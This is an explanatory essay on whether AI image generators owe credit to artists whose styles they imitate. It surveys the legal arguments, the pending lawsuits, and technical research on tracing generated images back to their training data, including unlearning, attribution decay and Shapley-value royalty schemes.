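Even if a label on an AI-generated image survived every upload and every viewer understood it, it would still leave out the illustrator whose style the user asked for. Some people think this omission wrongs her and misleads her audience, while others think nobody owes credit for a style, whatever tool they use to imitate it. US law gives her no general right to credit for her style, so anyone who wants AI companies to name her has to argue for a new duty.

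### Style as the product of a finite life

Leitch and Chen (2025), in *Unlimited Editions*, base their case on artists' mortality. A painter can finish only so many pictures in her working life, and her style is the way of seeing she arrives at by struggling with the influence of earlier painters and the limits of her materials. Their main example is the Impressionists, whose loose brushwork was partly a response to paint tubes and photography. Metal tubes, which John G. Rand invented in 1841, let these painters carry ready-mixed colours outdoors, and photography had taken over much of the work of exact depiction. A generator can reproduce the brushwork for anyone who types "Renoir", but the image file contains nothing about how the style came about.

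Art historians used to record influence between artists carefully. The Netherlands Institute for Art History gave each artwork in its classification several entry points, because artists influence one another in several ways. LAION-5B, the huge collection of web images from which Stable Diffusion's training data came, pairs each image with its accompanying online text and puts a Renoir in the same category as a photograph of a Renoir reproduction. Leitch and Chen therefore want generated images to carry a record of the artists they draw on.

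They also worry about what Kate Compton calls a "Bach faucet", a system that makes something people value worthless by producing so much of it.

This helps explain why artists take the imitation of their style personally, but it is a weaker argument for credit, because naming the illustrator in the metadata doesn't make the imitations any less plentiful. Leitch and Chen also observe that the art market already separates real Renoirs from perfect imitations, using catalogues of each artist's known works and records of ownership, and they expect generators to do the Impressionists little harm. The artists at risk are living ones, who have to keep selling new work. If every style grows out of a struggle with earlier styles, an honest record of the illustrator's style would also have to include sources from well before her.

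### What credit could do for artists and buyers

Geddes relies more on the practical effects of credit, starting with money. People who enjoy an adaptation often look for the original. Of the 80 million copies of *The Lord of the Rings* sold since 1938, readers bought almost a third between 2001 and 2003, when the films came out. Geddes also cites research in which digital sampling raised sales of the original songs, especially when listeners could easily identify the sample. If viewers could see the illustrator's name with the picture of the flooded railway station, some might commission her.

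The comparison is imperfect because nobody could get Tolkien's prose by watching the films, whereas a user who already has a free picture in the illustrator's style may not need another. In a 2024 Society of Authors survey cited by Geddes, a quarter of illustrators reported losing work to AI. Some of the clients who left must have known whose work they were replacing.

Geddes has better evidence that credit protects reputations. In 1992 the novelist Stephen King sued the makers of a film marketed as "Stephen King's *The Lawnmower Man*". They owned the film rights to his short story, so copyright wasn't in dispute, but King objected that the title implied his involvement. He testified that reviewers had treated the film as his failure. The courts barred that use of his name but let the film-makers say the film was "based upon" his story. A credit for style would need similar care. The label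 "AI-generated, imitating the drawings of", followed by a name, tells viewers where the look came from without suggesting that the artist made the picture.

Members of the American alt-right used the cartoonist Sarah Andersen's style, including her distinctive handwriting, for cartoons that advocated genocide. Outraged fans who couldn't tell that the cartoons weren't hers wrote to her, and she received so many late-night calls that she changed her phone number.

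Credit also matters to buyers, who can use an artist's name to judge roughly what they will get and to understand what they are looking at. Han van Meegeren sold forged Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s, and critics admired his *Supper at Emmaus*. Once they knew it was a forgery, they noticed that the figures' hollow eyes looked more like 1930s celebrity portraits than anything from the seventeenth century. Someone who sees the illustrator's style only in unattributed AI pictures could similarly mistake where and when it began. Missing credit can distort history for decades, as it did for Willie Mae Thornton, who recorded "Hound Dog" before Elvis Presley.

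Geddes's strongest point may be her explanation of why artists managed for so long without a legal right to credit. Until recently, few people had the skill to imitate a distinctive style convincingly, and those who did usually belonged to a community that could punish them. French chefs, for example, shame colleagues who use a recipe without credit and stop sharing recipes with them. A stranger with a ChatGPT account doesn't need the skill and may not care what illustrators think of him. This argument depends only on the loss of that informal protection, not on anyone owning a style.

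Geddes wants each output's metadata to list the copyrighted training data. That list could be short and informative for the model that 5you trained on Kim Jung Gi's drawings. For a large general model, it would be either unmanageably long or much like the EU's training-data summary, which doesn't name individual artists. The proposal therefore works best for small models built to imitate one person, but the makers of those models are also the hardest to regulate.

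### Why others want style to stay free

Artists learn by imitating one another, and much good work stays close to the work it imitates. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI*, a blog post from March 2023, gives the example of Silverchair, a band that could sound like a mix of Nirvana and Pearl Jam. If those bands had owned the grunge sound, they might have sued Silverchair. The American series *Avatar: The Last Airbender* looks so much like Japanese animation that many viewers think it is Japanese.

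These are strong reasons against letting anyone own a style. They count for less against requiring credit, because an artist can give credit without needing permission. Silverchair could have thanked Nirvana on the album sleeve and released the same songs. Opponents of credit have to show that a duty to give credit would itself do harm.

One problem is deciding where the list of credits would stop. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 trademark case, the US Supreme Court considered what would happen if the seller of an old film had to credit everyone in its line of origin. For the musical film *Carmen Jones*, the credits would include Oscar Hammerstein, who wrote the stage musical, Georges Bizet, who wrote the opera it was based on, and Prosper Mérimée, who wrote the original story. Each of them contributed to an identifiable work, but the influences on a style are harder to count,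 and the illustrator probably couldn't list her own.

A general duty to credit influences would also apply to people. A student who paints in her teacher's manner would have to say so, and so would a comic artist whose panels resemble Jack Kirby's. Geddes accepts this objection, so she rejects both this duty and a ban on imitating styles, and would regulate only AI. But AI and human work may be hard to separate. If an illustrator generates a background with AI and paints the figures herself, it isn't clear whether her picture would need a list of sources.

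Some work depends on leaving out credit. Speechwriters and ghostwriters sell words for others to use as their own, and a parody or work of appropriation art may succeed only if the audience is briefly confused. Each trade has developed its own rules. For example, Hollywood guilds negotiate screen credits, while some newspapers print articles without bylines. A single rule for every AI output would ignore these differences.

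Creative Commons supports attribution but doesn't want to make all of it compulsory. In a 2026 brief, it points to academic citation, which professional courtesy, reputation and institutional guidelines sustain even where the law doesn't require it. It also notes that some sources are much easier to credit than others. A chatbot that summarises a news article it has fetched can link to that article, but it can't easily link to the sources it learned from in training. For images, the closest equivalent to the fetched article is a drawing that the user uploads as a guide.

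Crediting norms worked reasonably well for Studio Ghibli, whose name spread along with the pictures. They will probably work less well for a little-known illustrator, who needs the credit more.

### Where US copyright draws the line

US copyright protects the particular way an artist expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and courts usually treat style as part of the idea. In 1972, a federal court gave the example of Picasso, who could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women. Any other artist could still paint three women in the Cubist manner, provided that the new picture didn't substantially copy his. To win an infringement claim, the copyright owner normally has to show that the two works are "substantially similar" in their protected expression. If the illustrator has never drawn a flooded railway station, she may have no drawing to compare with the AI picture.

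The line between style and protected expression is not always clear. In 1987 a New York court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan, and wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". The poster also shared much of the cover's subject and layout. In *Williams v. Gaye*, an appeals court upheld a verdict that the song "Blurred Lines" copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". A dissenting judge objected that her colleagues had let Gaye's family copyright a musical style, which the majority denied.

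The Creative Commons post concludes that a shared style can contribute to a finding of substantial similarity but can't establish it alone, which seems a fair reading of the cases. The illustrator's chances therefore improve if the generator also reproduces her composition or characters, and are poor if it reproduces only her palette and line.

### Why other US laws don't fill the gap

The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 gives some artists a right to have their names on their work. It covers paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures that exist as single originals or in signed editions of up to 200, and some photographs made for exhibition. Illustrations for commercial publication don't qualify. The right also ends with the artist's death, so Kim Jung Gi's family couldn't use it. Even a qualifying artist can claim credit only for works she made, which excludes an AI picture that imitates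 her style.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from deliberately removing copyright management information, such as an author's name attached to a file, when they know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help someone infringe copyright. Several judges have let such claims proceed against AI companies. In *The Intercept Media v. OpenAI*, Judge Jed Rakoff found that deliberate removal could include using software to extract articles from web pages while knowing that it would drop the authors' names.

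But the rule doesn't require anyone to add a name. Geddes also argues that it covers only copies of a work, so a new picture in the same style isn't covered. Artists are still testing the rule. According to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*, a judge dismissed a proposed class action over information allegedly removed from art used to train AI, but allowed the artist to revise the complaint.

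The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, prohibits false claims about the origin of goods. If a seller offers an AI picture as the illustrator's work, she can sue him for passing off. Selling her work under his own name is called reverse passing off, and artists used to sue over that too, until the *Dastar* decision.

In that case, a company called Dastar edited a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it on video as its own product. Twentieth Century Fox, which had owned the copyright, complained that it got no credit. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, so Dastar could truthfully call itself the origin of its videotapes. As a result, the illustrator can't use the Lanham Act against a user who posts the flooded station under his own name. She would have struggled before 2003 too, because some courts required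 a nearly complete copy of the plaintiff's work.

The decision also weakened an assurance that Congress had relied on. When the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, an official working group cited this part of the Lanham Act as a substitute for a right of attribution. Geddes nevertheless thinks *Dastar* was right to reject a general duty to give credit and doesn't want Congress to overturn the decision.

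Even the rights artists still have can be slow to enforce. In 2023 the writer Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written. Amazon at first declined to remove them because she hadn't registered her name as a trademark, and acted only after she went to the press.

### Moral rights in France

Moral rights protect an author's personal connection to a work, separately from the right to earn money from it. France has some of the strongest. Article L121-1 of its intellectual property code gives authors the right to respect for their name, their authorship and their work. Authors can't sell this right, but it lasts forever and passes to their heirs, so it could help a dead artist's family. It covers magazine illustrations as well as paintings. Since 1895, France has also punished people who fraudulently put an artist's name on a painting or drawing.

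None of this gives an artist a right to credit for a style. The artist Christo became famous for wrapping buildings and landscapes in fabric. In 1986, a Paris appeal court protected his wrapping of the Pont Neuf, a bridge in the city, against people who wanted to sell images of it. The next year, another Paris court let an advertising agency use pictures of objects wrapped in his manner. It held that the law protected identifiable works, not a whole family of forms that shared a style.

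If the illustrator lived in France, she could insist that a magazine credit her when it printed her drawing, but she would have no clear claim over the flooded station. America's weak moral rights therefore explain only part of the gap, because even France, which takes authors' names very seriously, attaches the duty of credit to works rather than styles.

### The market-dilution argument

Some rightsholders are pursuing a different argument, based on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. If courts accept it, AI companies could have to pay for training data, but no one would gain rights in a style. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

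In May 2025 the US Copyright Office argued, in a pre-publication report on AI training, that AI-generated works can harm the market for human-made works by diluting it. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, it reasoned, people will probably buy fewer human-written ones. The Office counted this as harm even when no AI novel is substantially similar to any particular book, and it specifically mentioned outputs with a similar style.

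Judge Vince Chhabria took up the idea in June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors objected to Meta training its language model, Llama, on their books. Testers couldn't get Llama to reproduce more than about fifty words from any of the books. Chhabria thought it could still harm authors by producing countless books similar enough in subject or genre to compete with theirs. He thought AI novels probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Meta still won because these authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, so his remarks on the theory don't bind other courts.

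Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected the same kind of argument. He called training on lawfully acquired books "quintessentially transformative" and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. Chhabria replied that no child can produce millions of books. He has a point about scale, but scale alone doesn't settle whether copyright should protect anyone from lawful competition.

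Geddes thinks Chhabria's approach would replace substantial similarity with "substitutive similarity", a standard based on whether buyers would accept one work in place of another. A person who made a single imitation would infringe only if it closely resembled a protected work, but a company whose system could make millions of imitations might lose a case over much less resemblance. Geddes fears that human creators would eventually face the same standard.

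Her warning is somewhat overstated. Meta had copied whole books to train Llama, and that copying needed a legal excuse whatever Llama wrote afterwards. A novelist who reads a romance and writes another hasn't copied anything in the legal sense, so the question of fair use never arises. The danger is more real for people who make copies as they work, such as a painter who photocopies the illustrator's drawings for practice and later sells original pictures in the same manner. The Authors Alliance, a writers' group, raises a similar concern in a brief to a New York court, which Kang (2026) quotes in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*: "[A] legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it."

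Law professor Christopher Yoo takes a position between the two judges. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), he argues that courts can't decide the market question just by asking whether the outputs infringe, or just by finding that training led to lost sales.

Dilution claims and credit address different problems for the illustrator. A successful dilution claim might force a company to license her drawings, but viewers still wouldn't learn her name. Geddes offers credit as the safer alternative because it leaves everyone free to imitate. But credit protects her income less, since a publisher who wants a cheap cover can read her name in the metadata and use the picture anyway.

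### The lawsuits in December 2026

No US court has yet given a final answer on dilution, and none of the main cases is likely to create a duty to credit a style.

| Case | Latest position | Bearing on style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Meta won on fair use in June 2025 | Non-binding support for the dilution theory |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | A $1.5 billion settlement received final approval in July 2026 | The settlement concerned pirated books |
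| *In re OpenAI* | The parties are contesting fair use before Judge Sidney Stein | Could produce a ruling on dilution |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Hearing on 29 September 2027, with no trial date | Includes trademark claims based on artists' names and styles |
| Studios against Midjourney | Still exchanging evidence in autumn 2026 | Mainly about film and television characters |

Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the settlement resolved claims that Anthropic had pirated authors' work. The settlement leaves Alsup's reasoning about lawfully acquired books in place, but only as one trial judge's opinion.

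The dispute over dilution has moved to the OpenAI litigation, where the Authors Alliance's brief is one of 56 from outside groups. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues there that harm to authors' markets counts and that OpenAI relies too heavily on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. Opponents of the theory are also campaigning outside court. *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argues that copyright exists to promote new markets and creators, and the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) is subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement".

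Rightsholders gained some support on 29 September 2026, when a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing research tool. Madigan (2026) argues that the decision should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed this wasn't a generative AI case. The case also didn't concern artistic style.

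*Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed by Sarah Andersen and other artists in January 2023, comes closest to the illustrator's situation. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), copyright claims are proceeding against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and Lanham Act claims against Midjourney alone. The artists say that Midjourney's chief executive shared a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles its system could imitate, making it look as if those artists endorsed the product. They also claim that the recurring look of their work is trade dress, a kind of trademark in a product's appearance.

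The trade dress claim has a precedent of sorts in a 1992 New York court decision that protected the look of paintings by the Israeli artist Itzchak Tarkay against a rival's similar posters. The copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg called the decision "troublesome", partly because Tarkay's style resembled "a Matisse crossed with a Modigliani". If the *Andersen* artists win on this claim, they will have a much stronger right than credit, because a trademark owner can stop confusing imitations.

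Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have an easier task against Midjourney because they complain of pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, and copyright protects characters far more readily than style. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The data could show in unusual detail whose pictures a commercial generator was trained on, but the order sends it only to the studios' lawyers and experts. Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users, and that request was still pending in October.

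### Accuracy and cost

Both sides can agree that artists deserve respect and that nobody should own Cubism. They disagree more about whether a credit would be accurate. An artist's name in a prompt shows whose style the user wanted, but not how much that artist's work contributed to the picture. Attribution decay makes this contribution harder to measure, since removing any one source changes an output less as the training set grows. A wrong name could do more harm than a missing one, because it links an artist to a picture she had nothing to do with and gives her credit that belongs to someone else. Even a perfect record of Tarkay's influence on a picture wouldn't settle whether to also name Matisse, who influenced Tarkay.

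Supporters of credit can answer that it doesn't have to be complete, since a historian's footnotes are useful without listing every book that shaped her thinking. The comparison works when a user types an artist's name or uploads a drawing. It works much less well for what the model learned in training, because a historian knows which books she consulted for a given claim, whereas a generator doesn't retrieve its training images when it makes a picture.

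The other disagreement is about who should bear the burden of imitation. Without a duty to credit the artist, she has to search for imitations and explain that she didn't make them, and buyers can't find her real work. Geddes would shift the burden to AI companies, which profit from the imitations. A company of OpenAI's size could manage that, but a hobbyist with a free model might not be able to. If websites began refusing pictures without a list of sources, illustrators who use AI for a small part of their work would have to supply one too.

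A duty to credit only the artists whom users name in their prompts would avoid most of these problems and would seldom credit the wrong artist. But users could easily get around it by describing an illustrator's palette, line and favourite subjects without naming her.

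## Tracing a generated image to its training data

A company that wants to credit artists for what its model learned in training must first work out which artists to name. Data attribution tries to compute which training examples influenced a given output. Suppose the company has a complete list of its training pictures, knows who made each one and can run some experiments. It wants to know whether the illustrator's drawings influenced the picture of the flooded railway station.

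### Leaving pictures out and training again

Researchers usually define influence by a counterfactual test, which asks whether the output would change if the developer had left certain pictures out of the training set. To run the test, the company removes the illustrator's drawings, trains a second model from scratch and gives both models the same prompt:

influence = difference(picture from the full model, picture from the model without her drawings)

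The models trained with and without the drawings must also start from the same random noise, because a diffusion model makes a different picture from each random start. Two models trained separately on the same data tend to turn the same noise into similar pictures, so a large difference suggests that the drawings influenced the picture. Researchers measure the difference pixel by pixel, or with a network that compares what the pictures show.

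Each test takes a complete training run. A company might pay for one run if a particular illustrator complained. But finding a picture's sources without a suspected source would take a run for every picture in the training set, and Stable Diffusion's training data contained hundreds of millions. Testing groups of artists takes even more runs, because 20 artists form more than a million possible combinations and each needs its own model. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, accept the counterfactual definition but call a direct search for the most influential pictures computationally infeasible. Practical methods therefore approximate the test, and the best way to check them is to retrain a model without the pictures they identify.

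### Searching for similar pictures

The simplest approximation is to look for training pictures that resemble the output. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and the software returns the training pictures whose lists are closest to the output's. This is fast, but a training picture can resemble the output without having influenced it. The flooded station may look like a certain photograph only because both show a platform at night.

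Much the same team had tried to improve this search a year earlier, in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023). They trained Stable Diffusion a little further on either one picture of an object or a handful of pictures in one style, so they already knew some of the pictures that influenced what the customised model then generated. Each customisation took about six minutes, which let them make more than 18,000 models and over four million pictures. They then tuned the search to give each generated picture and its examples similar lists of numbers.

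The researchers hid the examples among a million random pictures from the web and counted how many appeared in the top ten search results. One set of models imitated painters such as Cézanne and Botero, whose works the researchers hadn't used to tune the image encoder. For prompts based on captions from ChatGPT, a search with the widely used encoder CLIP found 23% of these painters' examples before tuning and 32% afterwards. Picking ten pictures at random would have found about one in 100,000. A perfect score was impossible because each painter had twelve examples on average, too many to fit in the top ten. But style was clearly harder to trace than objects, for which the same encoder's score rose from 64% to 75%.

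This is encouraging for models like the one 5you trained on Kim Jung Gi's drawings, where a small, known set of pictures had a large effect, but less so for a general model. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on 1,000 unrelated photographs at once, an encoder's score on the customised models predicted its performance less reliably.

The software can also convert similarity into percentages, which could easily be mistaken for royalty shares. Wang and colleagues calibrated these percentages by dividing all the influence among the added examples and assigning none to the millions of pictures from the original training, though they acknowledge that those pictures also influenced the output.

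### Unlearning the generated picture

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on a certain picture. The company could unlearn each training picture in turn and check whether the model still handled the flooded station well, but that would take as many rounds of unlearning as there are pictures. The 2024 method reverses the procedure. It unlearns the generated picture once, then measures which training pictures the model now reproduces worse:

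score of a training picture = error after unlearning − error before

The error is the gap between the noise in a picture and the model's estimate of that noise, which developers also reduce in training. If unlearning the generated image of the station greatly increases the error for one drawing of dark water, that drawing probably influenced the image. Careless unlearning would damage the whole model, so the method penalises changes to weights that matter for other pictures. It also changes only the small part of the network that links words in the prompt to areas of the image.

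Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining. They generated 110 pictures with a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each picture, they removed the 500 or 4,000 training photographs with the highest scores, trained a new model from scratch and generated the picture again from the same noise. They repeated the test with several other methods, including D-TRAK, which estimates a training photograph's influence from how it changes the model's weights during training.

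| How they chose the photographs to remove | Rise in error on the generated picture, in thousandths (500 / 4,000 removed) | Similarity of the new picture to the original, where 1 is the maximum (500 / 4,000 removed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 3.5 / 3.5 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Similarity search (DINO encoder, untuned) | 4.8 / 8.1 | 0.74 / 0.63 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 / 9.6 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 / 9.8 | 0.73 / 0.64 |

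Unlearning clearly beat random choice and did slightly better than D-TRAK on the first measure. The test is limited, however, because even removing random photographs and retraining lowered the similarity to 0.79 (top row). I expect this is mostly because no two training runs are identical.

Removing the 500 most influential ones lowered it only to about 0.73. Removing a single drawing would have a far smaller effect, probably indistinguishable from that random variation.

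The method did much better than the tuned similarity search at finding the examples behind models customised to artists' styles, and about as well for models customised to objects. It can also examine one area of a picture at a time. In a generated street scene, it traced a stop sign and a motorcycle to different photographs, so it might find separate sources for the water and the train in the station picture. It can't yet separate the sources of a picture's style from those of its subject, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

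### From two hours to 19 milliseconds

Unlearning is too slow for everyday use because the software has to measure the error on every training picture again for each new output. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues addressed this by distillation, which means training a fast system to imitate the results of a slow one. They generated 5,000 pictures, used an improved version of the unlearning method to rank 10,000 likely sources for each, and tuned a similarity search to give the same rankings.

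On one graphics processor, the slow method took 2.28 hours per picture and D-TRAK took 46.7 seconds. The new search took 18.7 milliseconds, a reported speed-up of 2,500 to 400,000 times. Generating a picture took 21.5 seconds, so even a service that charges perhaps five or ten cents per picture could run the search on every output at little extra cost.

The search was somewhat less accurate than the improved slow method. Removing the search's top 500 photographs and retraining raised the error on the generated picture by 5.3 thousandths, compared with 5.8 for the slow method and 4.9 for the search before tuning.

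Wang and colleagues also applied the fast search to Stable Diffusion, searching 400 million web images for possible sources. Retraining Stable Diffusion for each test would have been too expensive, so they checked only whether the fast search agreed with the slow one. Good agreement shows that the fast search imitates the slow one well, but not that Stable Diffusion would generate a different picture had it been trained without the top-ranked images.

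The fast search also gives only a ranking, not a measure of how much each source contributed. The first picture on the list might have shaped the station strongly, or hardly more than the thousandth did. A credit system that always named the top result would credit somebody even when no source stood out.

### Attribution decay

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to run the counterfactual test without retraining or estimates, and published their results in *Nature Communications* on 18 August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built each generator as an ensemble of many smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. To see what the ensemble would generate without a particular picture, they switched off every model trained on it.

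For example, if an ensemble had ten parts and three of them were trained on the illustrator's drawings, the researchers would switch off those three. The other seven, whose weights her drawings had not affected, would then generate the image of the station from the same noise.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included celebrity portraits and paintings. They trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data for comparison. By standard measures, the ensembles' images were about as good as the ordinary models', although the ensembles did poorly when they had little data.

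For each generated picture, the researchers removed one source at a time and collected the alternative versions. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original to the version that differs most:

radius = largest value of difference(*x*, *x₋ᵢ*) over all sources *i*

Here *x* is the original picture and *x₋ᵢ* is the version without source *i*. If the radius is small, no single removal changed the picture much. The radius shrank as the number of training images, *n*, grew, and it followed an inverse power law:

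radius ≈ *c* / *n*^α

The constants *c* and α are positive, so each doubling of the training set reduces the radius by the same percentage. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. But a power law never reaches zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a change is treated as zero.

The finding held for differences in pixels and in meaning, and for models that follow text prompts. Because one picture is a smaller share of a larger training set, the researchers also kept the removed share constant, and the radius still shrank. Finally, they repeated the test by training 1,282 separate models instead of switching off parts of an ensemble. According to Kaptur, a website about visual technology, these models used small sets of handwritten digits. This is good evidence that the ensemble method didn't create the effect, but for the larger collections the result still depends on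 the assumption that ensembles behave like ordinary generators.

For artists, the most relevant tests removed several pictures at a time. In six ensembles, each source was every photograph of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. Kaptur describes two examples with different outcomes. A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a painting from the 1400s, which may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's works changed the picture substantially. With a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left the picture essentially the same. These two ensembles show that an artist's whole output can become dispensable as the training set grows, but they are too few to show how quickly this happens or for which artists.

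Dai and Gifford also checked how often the closest-looking training picture was the cause of an output. In the models trained on tens of thousands of images, it almost never was. This is probably due in part to the decay itself, and not only to a weakness of similarity search. If no single picture has a noticeable effect, any picture that a search names will count as a false attribution.

### Two artists with the same style

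Dai argues that if removing any single source leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That is reasonable, but the sources may still have contributed together, and some of them may deserve credit.

Suppose two illustrators, Ana and Bo, draw in the same unusual style, and a model can imitate it if it trained on the work of either. Give the model a value of 1 if it can produce the style and 0 if it can't:

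| Artists in the training set | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Ana and Bo | 1 |
| Ana only | 1 |
| Bo only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either Ana or Bo alone leaves the value at 1, so each gets a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Yet the style disappears if the developer removes both. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would not have survived if only one of the fires had been absent, but fire still caused the damage.

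The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, handles this case better. It adds the sources one at a time, records how much each one raises the value, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Order | Ana's contribution | Bo's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, then Bo | 1 | 0 |
| Bo, then Ana | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

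The shares add up to 1, the full value of the style. An artist whose work makes no difference in any order gets 0, so the method distinguishes her from Ana and Bo, while the removal test gives all three the same score.

With 1,000 interchangeable artists, each would get a thousandth. Under the Shapley value, any one artist's share can therefore become tiny as the training set grows, as Dai and Gifford say. But contrary to their account, the total stays at 1 however many artists share it. A thousandth is too little for a credit line but could still justify a payment into a common fund.

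The retraining experiments from 2024 suggest that real models behave somewhat like this. Their training set of 118,287 photographs was close in size to Dai and Gifford's largest. Removing the 4,000 photographs most similar to a generated picture, about 3.4% of the set, lowered its similarity to the original from 0.79 to 0.63. A group of photographs can matter a good deal even if no single photograph does. Dai accepts the extreme version of this point: he told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that the model obviously wouldn't exist if every artwork were removed from the training data.

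### What Shapley values can't settle

An equal split isn't always fair. If Ana spent ten years developing the style and Bo copied it from her, the Shapley value still gives each of them half, because it depends only on what their pictures contribute to the model. If nine websites repost Ana's drawings and count as separate sources, her share falls from a half to an eleventh. A dishonest user could do this deliberately.

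Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, a different team from the one behind the unlearning method, recognise that owners could inflate their shares by adding material that isn't theirs. They propose using Shapley values to divide royalties. For each combination of owners, they measure how likely a model trained on that combination would be to generate the picture in question. They then calculate each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero and divide by the total:

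owner's royalty share = owner's Shapley value / sum of all owners' Shapley values

The researchers tried this with Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. They started with a base model trained on other artists' paintings, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. The painter whose style a picture imitated got the largest share of the credit, and when a picture blended styles, the painters of those styles shared the credit.

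For pictures unrelated to any of the four painters, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this sensible because it favours nobody. But the shares always add up to 100%, so each painter would receive about a quarter of the royalties on a picture to which none of them had contributed much. A real system would need a rule for paying nobody or sending the money elsewhere.

Four painters form only 16 combinations, but for a commercial model with millions of contributors, the calculation is infeasible without shortcuts. The researchers expect their system to work best with a few large owners.

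Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, extended the idea to 258 Post-Impressionist painters, who can be combined in more than 10^77 ways. They trained Stable Diffusion further on 5,000 works by these painters. To imitate a model trained on only some of the painters, they prompted the full model with only those painters' names. They did this for 700 combinations, fitted a statistical model to the results and calculated the Shapley values from the fitted model.

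To check the values, they trained models on random halves of the group and compared the average aesthetic score of each model's pictures with the predicted score. The correlation was about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores from removing one painter at a time had a correlation of almost exactly zero. These results from real paintings support the argument about Ana and Bo, although a correlation of 0.4 is too low to base anyone's income on.

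The experiment also measured how attractive a model's pictures were on average, not whose style appeared in a particular picture. The shortcut assumes that a prompt for Van Gogh gives much the same result whether or not the model trained on the other painters. Lu and colleagues found it tracked the results of real training fairly well, but it may miss cases where one painter's work improves the imitation of another's.

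### From 160,000 images to a billion

Dai and Gifford's largest training set was about 640 times the size of their smallest. Kaptur puts the training sets of commercial models at around a billion images, roughly 6,000 times the size of the study's largest set. If the power law continues that far, a single source will matter even less in a commercial generator than it did in the study. This extrapolates far beyond the study's data, but the direction is plausible.

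Whether the decay applies to a particular illustrator depends on what the extra images show. Dai and Gifford conjecture that it happens because training sets repeat the same visual features many times, so a model can still learn them from other sources when one is removed. A billion images surely contain thousands of sources for a sunset, but they may contain only one for an illustrator's odd way of drawing hands, and adding another million product photographs wouldn't change that.

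The decay persisted when Dai and Gifford used text prompts, but it might not when a user asks for one living artist by name. If nearly all the pictures captioned with the illustrator's name are her own, a model trained without them would have little information about what the name means, and the flooded station could come out in a generic style. A company could check this with one retraining run or with an ensemble, which would test her claim better than the average result for 744 painters does.

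The influence of famous artists is harder to remove. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a model that might still produce something like a Picasso after its developer had removed all of Picasso's work. When Yavuz asked about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, Dai called such scenarios speculative but said that traces of the painting elsewhere in the data could be enough, such as parodies or photographs with the painting in the background. Hockney's influence would then remain in the data through other people's pictures, even after the removal test had taken out his own files.

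Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* therefore overstates the finding when its headline adds that a new study "Says That's Impossible". Dai and Gifford studied whether a source changes a given output, not whether a company copied the source to train its model, which a training list can prove on its own. Gizmodo also reports that the researchers built their own models because the training data behind public ones wasn't available. An illustrator outside the company also lacks that data, and she can't run any of the tests described here without it.

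### Memorised pictures and proof of copying

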